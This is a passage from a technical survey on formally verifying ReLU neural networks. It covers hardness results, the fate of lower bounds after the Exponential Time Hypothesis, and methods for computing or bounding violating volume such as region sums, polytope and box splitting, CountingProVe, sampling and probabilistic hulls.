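The constructions so far use one input for each variable or vertex, so the number of inputs grows with the problem. If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers m stay fixed, the whole computation takes polynomial time. With w neurons in each layer, Montúfar's product from the second section gives at most on the order of wᵐᵈ regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that listing them all takes about wᵐᵈ time, up to a polynomial factor. As the previous section noted, measuring the violating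 part of each region exactly also takes polynomial time for fixed d.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, bound the complexity of yes-or-no verification for networks with one hidden layer. They use a method by David Avis and Komei Fukuda that enumerates the regions of any arrangement of N hyperplanes in d dimensions by solving on the order of d · Nᵈ⁺¹/d! linear programs. In each region, they solve one more linear program for each output inequality to check whether the network violates the property there. To find the violating volume, this check is replaced with a volume computation.

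The two-level lattice is a deeper kind of network. It divides a set of affine functions into groups, takes the minimum of each group and outputs the largest of these minima. With k affine functions, there are at most k(k − 1)/2 hyperplanes on which two of them are equal. These hyperplanes divide the input space into regions. Within each region the order of the functions doesn't change, so the output equals the same function throughout. In tests with two inputs and 8 to 64 functions, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of regions. With 64 functions there are 2,016 hyperplanes and at most about two million regions.

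Any ReLU network can be rewritten as a lattice, but this doesn't make the computation efficient for every network. The folding networks from the second section have exponentially many different affine pieces, so their lattices would be exponentially large.

A polynomial-time algorithm can also be very slow when the exponent is large. With one hidden layer and two inputs, doubling the width multiplies the bound on the number of regions by four. For the ACAS Xu architecture, which has six hidden layers and five inputs, the exponent is 30, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by about a billion.

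Efficient computation requires both the number of inputs and the depth to stay fixed. With a single input but unlimited depth, it is already NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The paper also considers whether networks with one hidden layer can be handled in time that is some function of d, the number of inputs, times a fixed power of the network's size. This is probably impossible, because such an algorithm could also be used to find cliques in graphs similarly fast.

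A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other. Given a graph whose vertices are coloured with k colours, the problem is to decide whether it has a clique with one vertex of each colour. The paper's network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and each input encodes a choice of vertex. If such a clique exists, the network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2, one point for each vertex and one for each edge between them. Otherwise, the largest output is at least one lower. An algorithm that computes the largest output with a fixed exponent in its running time would therefore contradict FPT ≠ W[1], the standard assumption that the exponent for finding cliques must grow with k.

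### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not say how slow an algorithm has to be. For such statements, both of these lines of work used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that there is some c > 0 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in less than 2ᶜⁿ time. (3-SAT is the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause.) OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic independently published another refutation. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

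2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

apart from a polynomial factor, and can also count the satisfying assignments.

Two kinds of lower bound are no longer supported. Stargalla and colleagues had concluded that no algorithm can count the linear regions of a network with n inputs and at least two hidden layers in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* had concluded that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of the network's size in the running time must grow in proportion to d, which would have made listing all regions essentially optimal. It had a similar bound for the number of layers when d is fixed.

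The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they still hold. The result on cliques also still holds if FPT ≠ W[1], an assumption that used to follow from the hypothesis but now has to be made separately.

The lost bounds may still be true, and slightly weaker hypotheses recover most of them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n. The network built from a formula has one input per variable, so under this hypothesis no algorithm can decide in time 2^O(n^0.99) whether a network with n inputs violates a property.

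For the bounds in terms of d, Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes Stefan Szeider's proposal to assume that a particular clique problem on a k-by-k grid of vertices has no algorithm much faster than trying all kᵏ choices. This assumption again rules out finding a clique of size k among n vertices in time n raised to a power that grows more slowly than k. Since the network for cliques has only k inputs, the old bound on verification would follow too.

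The refutation doesn't provide a faster verifier either. The reductions turn formulas into networks, and using the new algorithm would require turning a network into a formula with few variables. Fortnow notes that, for the same reason, the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

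### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so adding a little random noise might make the computation easy. In the construction for the cube, noise could obscure the answer because the largest output is 1/4 however long the formula is, while the effects of noise in thousands of weights can add up to more than 1/4.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) avoids this with a network whose safety margin grows with the formula. The network has one hidden layer with four neurons per clause, plus one that is always inactive before noise is added. Its largest output on the unit cube is one third of the maximum number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. By a theorem of Johan Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90 percent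 of the clauses. With c clauses, the largest output is 20c/60 for satisfiable formulas and at most 18c/60 for the others, so a threshold of 19c/60 leaves a margin of at least c/60 on either side.

Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. On average, this changes the output by at most about 0.009c anywhere on the cube, roughly half the margin. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−c/8). If an exact verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, it would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

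This is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's theorem that networks with random weights have few regions on average, because their bound is small only when there are few inputs. In Soltanalian's network, the neurons for each variable switch at xᵢ = 1/2. The noise typically shifts these boundaries by less than a thousandth, so they still cut through the whole cube. A formula with 50 variables gives at least 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵, with or without the noise.

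With a fixed number of inputs, a network with one hidden layer has only polynomially many regions, and the method of Ferlez and Shoukry verifies it in polynomial time. This is consistent with Soltanalian's theorem, which does not exclude fast algorithms for a fixed number of inputs or for networks with few unstable neurons. The theorem also does not show that trained networks are hard, because it concerns worst-case networks with random noise added. Stargalla and colleagues caution that their own results do not show this either, and suggest that the low region counts of trained networks might allow faster algorithms.

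## Computing or bounding the violating volume without listing every region

The hardness results in the last section limit every method in the worst case, but on a particular network one method can finish in seconds while another runs for days. The region sum has a term for every combination of neuron states that occurs, even when the differences between combinations don't affect whether the property holds. The violating set may therefore have a fairly simple shape even when the list of regions is long.

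### One polygon in 211 pieces

If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, all with positive output weights, its output is a convex function of the input, because each neuron's output is convex. If an output below some limit violates the property, the violating set is then a single convex polygon. When all 190 crossings of the 20 switching lines lie inside this polygon, the lines cut it into r(20, 2) = 211 pieces, and summing over regions requires computing the area of each piece. But the polygon has corners only where its boundary meets a switching line, and each line meets the boundary at most twice. If the polygon lies inside the domain, it has at most 40 corners, and the polygon area formula gives its whole area in one calculation instead of 211.

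In the smaller unit-square network from the first section, the output h₁ + h₂ is convex, so the safe inputs, where the output is at most 1/2, form one polygon with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (3/4, 1/4), (3/4, 3/4), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1). The polygon's area is 11/16, so the violating set has area 5/16, as before.

A program can recover such shapes by merging neighbouring pieces whose union is convex. To test two pieces, it collects the inequalities of each piece that also hold throughout the other. These inequalities define a polytope that contains both pieces, and the union is convex exactly when it equals this polytope.

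Merging saves little time, though, because the program must list the pieces first. In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) checked a property region by region, and in most of their tests, listing the regions took far longer than checking them. On one network with seven inputs, listing took 227 of the 244 seconds. They mention merging only as future work. A better way to save time is to avoid unnecessary cuts.

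### Cutting only where it matters for the property

A program that cuts layer by layer can test the property before it reaches the last layer. Before each cut, it computes lower and upper bounds on the output over the current piece. If these bounds show that the whole piece is safe or violates the property, the program leaves the piece uncut, however many neurons are still unstable there. Neurons that affect only outputs the property doesn't involve then cause no cuts.

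Good limits come from linear relaxation. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies between two linear functions of z:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these functions for the unstable neurons, layer by layer from the output back to the input, gives one linear function of x that is never above the network's output on the piece and another that is never below it. CROWN is a widely used program for this.

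Zhang and colleagues use the linear functions themselves to cut out polytopes. On the unit square, both pre-activations range from −1 to 1. With α = 1 for both neurons, the output is at least (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − 1, so every input with x₁ > 3/4 violates the property. This strip has area 8/32, compared with 10/32 for the whole violating set.

The program next splits the square by the state of the second neuron. Above the diagonal x₁ = x₂ this neuron is inactive, and the lower function x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives the violating triangle exactly, with area 2/32. Below the diagonal the neuron is active, and the function 2x₁ − 1 gives a polygon of area 7/32. The two polygons are disjoint, so the violating area is at least 9/32. The program obtains this bound without cutting along the first neuron's line.

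The upper functions give an upper bound on the violating area, which is looser than the lower bound in this example. Before the split, they rule out no part of the input region, so the violating area could be as large as 1. After the split, the upper bound falls to 2/3. Splitting the first neuron as well makes both bounds exact.

The full algorithm uses gradient ascent to choose the values of α that maximize the polytope's volume, which it estimates from random points. It then splits the subregion with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the true set, either by halving one input's range or by separating the two states of an unstable neuron. A neuron in a deeper layer has a bent boundary, so the algorithm cuts along a hyperplane that approximates it, which keeps the pieces disjoint polytopes. Once the algorithm has split every unstable neuron, the approximation is exact, so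 in the worst case it must again list every region.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine small networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 21 hidden neurons. An exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes on average to compute the set of inputs for which the first output is largest. Their algorithm covered an estimated 91 percent of that set with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds. For the parking-lot classifier, two polytopes were enough to prove that the network is correct on at least 95.2 percent of the first lot, so at most 4.8 percent can violate the property.

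Partial coverage can leave a loose bound on a small violation rate. If 1 percent of the domain violates the property and the polytopes cover 75 percent of the correct inputs, the upper bound on the rate is just under 26 percent. A tight bound needs almost complete coverage of the correct set, or close-fitting polytopes around the violating set. In *PREMAP*, the later version, Zhang and colleagues needed 677 polytopes and ten minutes to cover 75 percent of the target set for the Rejoin controller on the largest domain they tried. The number of polytopes rose steeply as the required coverage approached 100 percent.

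The same algorithm can handle images if it splits neurons instead of inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered 75 percent of the correctly classified inputs with 563 polytopes in six minutes. This required an improvement that uses each split to also tighten the bounds on other neurons, without which 733 polytopes covered 17 percent. When the pixels in an 8-by-7 patch could take any value, 954 polytopes covered only 21 percent.

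These percentages are sampling estimates of the polytopes' share of the domain, because computing exact volumes in 784 dimensions is infeasible. Every input in the polytopes is still guaranteed to be correct. Unlike the 2023 algorithm, PREMAP never checks the exact volume, so its positive answers hold only up to sampling error.

### Splitting the domain into boxes

Boxes are easier to handle than polytopes because the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues starts with the whole domain as one box and uses a standard verifier to check whether the box contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains only one kind, it is finished. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. The finished boxes are disjoint, so the violating volume is the total volume of the violating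 ones.

The number of boxes depends on the boundary of the violating set, not on the number of activation regions. A box deep inside the violating set may need no further splitting even if it contains millions of activation regions. Slanted boundaries are a problem because no finite number of boxes can fill a triangle exactly.

In the unit-square example, the vertical edge at x₁ = 3/4 fits a grid of squares with side 1/4, but the two slanted edges each run diagonally through one square. Those two squares are undecided, so the violating area is between 8/32 and 12/32. Halving the side of the undecided squares doubles their number and halves their total area. To narrow the gap between the bounds to 0.001, the algorithm needs squares with side 1/512, and 256 of them remain undecided. The subdivision would go on forever with continuous inputs, but on a grid of inputs it stops, at the latest when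 each box contains a single grid point.

Slanted edges are much harder to handle with boxes when the network has more inputs. Suppose a network with five inputs outputs their sum, and a sum above 5/2 violates the property on the unit cube. The network has one region, and the violation rate is 1/2 by symmetry. If the algorithm cuts the cube into boxes with side 1/256, the hyperplane where the sum equals 5/2 passes through about 10 billion of them, which hold 0.9 percent of the volume.

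Marzari and colleagues timed their algorithm on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The input domain was the unit cube, and a positive output violated the property. For comparison, the second column of the table gives the calculated number of regions that 64 neurons would make in a single layer in general position.

| Inputs | Regions for one layer of 64 (calculated) | Exact box splitting | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
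|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 20.78% in 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| 2 | 2,081 | 55.22% in 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 2 | 2,081 | 68.05% in 210 minutes | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 minutes |
| 5 | 8.3 million | over 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 minutes |
| 5 | 8.3 million | over 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| 5 | 8.3 million | over 24 hours | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 minutes |
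| 10 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | over 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |

With two inputs, the region sum would almost certainly have been faster. Two layers of 32 neurons can make at most 529² = 279,841 regions on a plane, and Hyperlyve listed about as many for TaxiNet in 78 seconds, though on a much larger computer. With five inputs, listing and measuring 8.3 million regions would take about 40 minutes on 64 cores, assuming Hyperlyve's listing speed for Rejoin and 10 milliseconds per volume. The true counts could be well above or below 8.3 million because these networks have two layers. With ten inputs, listing 1.8 × 10¹¹ regions at the same listing speed would take over 300 days.

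### How CountingProVe gets its intervals

CountingProVe is the randomized method that Marzari and colleagues propose for cases where exact counting takes too long. One run works as follows.

1. Draw some random violating inputs from the current box.
2. Cut the box at their median along one coordinate, so that each side has about half of the violating volume.
3. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
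4. Repeat until exact counting finishes within a fraction of a second.
5. After s cuts, multiply the violating volume in the remaining box by 2ˢ, and then by a safety factor 2^(−β).

Each violating input survives all s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ. Without the safety factor, the average result therefore equals the true volume, even if the cuts are badly placed. By Markov's inequality, a result with the safety factor is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The method takes the smallest result of t runs, which is too high only if all t results are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper limit for the violation rate.

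Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99 percent for the whole interval. Their proof treats the two ends separately, so it guarantees only that both ends are correct with probability at least 98.4 percent. It also does not limit the width of the interval. Bad cuts make the results vary more between runs, and the smallest of 350 results can then fall far below the true rate.

For ACAS Xu, they used a property that 34 of the system's 45 networks violate. The property is that the score for "clear of conflict" should never be the highest when the intruder is distant and much slower. Exact counting did not finish within 24 hours for any of the five networks in their main results. CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave intervals such as 2.35 to 5.22 percent for one network and 0.45 to 5.01 percent, an 11-fold range, for another.

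### Plain sampling

Because CountingProVe's guarantee is itself probabilistic, the obvious alternative is to draw random inputs from the whole domain and count how many violate the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, n inputs give the violation rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Regardless of the number of regions, 38,005 random samples are enough for an error of 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence. For the ten-input network in the table, about 12,000 samples would give a 99 percent confidence interval as narrow as CountingProVe's. An ordinary computer can evaluate a network of this size on that many samples in less than a second, while CountingProVe took five hours.

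Sampling becomes harder when violations are rare and the relative error matters. To measure a rate p to within a fraction ε of its value, a Chernoff bound gives

n ≥ 3 ln(2/δ) / (ε²p).

Estimating a violation rate of one in a million to within 10 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence, requires about 2.3 billion inputs by this bound. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives 1.1 billion. Even 2.3 billion may be feasible for a small network. An ACAS Xu network needs 13,000 multiplications per input, so the total is about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do within minutes. Estimating a rate of one in a billion would take a thousand times as long.

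Showing only that the rate is small takes far fewer inputs. If 6.9 million random inputs contain no violation, the rate is below one in a million with 99.9 percent confidence. But no number of random inputs can prove that the rate is zero.

Sampling does not divide the input space into pieces, so there is no overlap to correct, and it works for any input distribution one can draw from. A slower method is worth using only if it provides something sampling cannot, such as a description of where the violations are or bounds that hold with certainty.

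### Certain bounds on a probability

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the domain into boxes and obtains guaranteed bounds before the splitting is finished. Its algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use linear relaxation to bound the network's output on each of them.
3. Use the boxes that turn out wholly safe or wholly violating to update running bounds on the probability of a violation, as in the region sum.
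4. Cut the remaining boxes in two and put the halves back among the undecided ones.

The boxes are disjoint, so the algorithm can add their probabilities. The bounds get arbitrarily close to each other if the algorithm keeps splitting every input's range and the output has zero probability of exactly equaling the limit. A slanted edge still produces many boxes, but the algorithm can leave the small ones undecided once the bounds are tight enough to answer the question.

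Independent inputs are the easy case, as with qCoral's boxes. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent inputs into correlated ones. The algorithm can also compare several probabilities, for example to prove that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80 percent as often as others. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors in adding up the probabilities.

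Their program took 21 seconds on average on an ACAS Xu task about the probability of correct outputs near given inputs. SpaceScanner, an earlier program that divides the domain into disjoint polytopes, took 33 minutes.

ProbStar, which Tran and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with pieces much closer to activation regions. It represents sets as stars, each defined by a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear inequalities on the weights. A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors. A ReLU whose neuron is unstable splits a star in two by the sign of the pre-activation, so the pieces are disjoint. Giving the weights a Gaussian distribution gives each final star a probability. ProbStar can save time by dropping branches with very low probability, but this widens the final interval.

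*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to boxes but places the cuts more carefully. A probabilistic hull is a box with sides parallel to the main axes of a Gaussian input distribution, which makes its probability easy to compute. The program samples inputs, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts separate safe samples from violating ones as well as possible, and its leaves are the new boxes. CROWN then tests whether each box is wholly safe or wholly violating. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so the bounds are still certain. The hulls meet only at their facets, which have probability zero.

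On nine ACAS Xu networks, the hull method left 1.5 to 7.6 percent of the probability undecided and took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar left 4.6 to 12.0 percent undecided and took 145 to 747 seconds. Basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours. The hull method ran on a GPU and ProbStar on CPU cores, but the hull method was still faster when neither ran in parallel.

Two details weaken the comparison. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on one of the nine networks in the test. Their branch and bound always cut the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues found that it works better in practice to estimate which cut improves the bounds most. The test therefore does not show that hulls are faster than the full program of Boetius and colleagues.

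The intervals are also wide compared with the violation probabilities. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, the hull method places the probability of a violation between 0.01 and 7.6 percent. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, interval widths ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points with the hull method and from 36 to 83 with ProbStar, depending on the network and the property. Sampling 38,005 random inputs would give an interval two percentage points wide in every case, but only with 99.9 percent confidence.

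### Networks with fewer regions

Another option is to train the network to have fewer regions. Girard-Satabin and colleagues trained networks to multiply their inputs and added a penalty for region boundaries close to the training points. In some cases the penalty reduced the number of regions by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it also made the networks less accurate, and comparable accuracy was hard to reach. The time to list the regions fell from 227 to 16 seconds for one design with seven inputs, but rose from 0.7 to 17 seconds for another with four inputs.

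The method in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* needs no retraining. It finds neurons that are active on at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent of sampled inputs and, if a small enough shift will do it, changes their biases so that each neuron is either active on all the samples or inactive on all of them. It also merges neurons whose outputs rise and fall together, and adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel the average error.

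The table gives averages over five networks with 125 hidden neurons that approximate a function of two inputs with several peaks. R² measures how closely a network matches the function, with 1 for a perfect match. The smaller network is a new one with 20 percent fewer neurons, trained to imitate the original.

| Network | Regions | R² | Time to produce from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | none |
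| rewritten | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 3 seconds |
| smaller network | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 765 seconds |

Rewriting removed 16 percent of the regions but made the average error more than four times as large. The smaller network had fewer regions and was more accurate, but took longer to train. Both reductions in the number of regions are modest for a region sum, where the count can vary by many powers of ten.

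The experiments also show that the region count does not determine the running time of every method. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights had more regions (8,560 on average) than networks trained without it, but an integer-programming solver found their minimum in 10 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for the others.

The violating volume computed for a rewritten network applies only to that network, so it is directly useful only if the rewritten network is the one in use. The rewritten network can still be used to bound the original's violating volume if their outputs provably differ by at most e everywhere in the domain. If an output above t violates the property, the original's violating volume is at least the volume where the rewritten output exceeds t + e, and at most the volume where it exceeds t − e. An average error measured on test inputs is not enough to establish these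 bounds.

### Choosing a method

Two quick checks come before choosing a method. If a standard verifier proves that no input violates the property, the violating volume is zero. Otherwise, a plain random sample gives a rough estimate of the violation rate. The choice of method then depends mostly on whether the answer must hold with certainty.

One can also combine linear relaxation with the region sum. Linear relaxation first identifies large boxes that are wholly safe or wholly violating, and the region sum then handles the smaller boxes that remain. The sum has fewer terms in these boxes because fewer neurons are unstable, and it gives the exact violating volume even where the boundary is slanted. The boxes are disjoint, and so are the regions inside each box, so adding the violating volumes from both steps gives the total.

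The limits in the table are rough estimates based on the published running times. For three to eight inputs, the neuron limits keep the one-layer forecast r(s, d) below 10 million regions. Larger networks are feasible if counts on random planes indicate fewer regions than forecast.

| Inputs | Unstable neurons | Expected violation rate | Guarantee required | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any number | any number | zero | certain | standard verifier, if it finishes |
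| any number | any number | 1 percent or more | within one percentage point, 99.9% confidence | 38,005 random inputs |
| any number | any number | about one in a million | within 10 percent of the rate, 99.9% confidence | 2.3 billion random inputs, or importance sampling |
| 1 or 2 | up to about 1,000 | any | exact | region sum |
| 3 to 8 | up to about 390 for 3 inputs, 66 for 5, 30 for 8 | any | exact | region sum |
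| 3 to 8 | more than that | several percent or more | certain bounds | polytope approximations, or boxes or hulls for Gaussian inputs |
| 3 to 8 | more than that | well below 1 percent | certain bounds | remove decided boxes, then sum regions in the rest |
| hundreds | few enough to split most of them | any | certain polytopes, estimated volume | polytope approximations that split neurons |
| hundreds | many | above zero | certain bounds close to the rate | no practical method yet |
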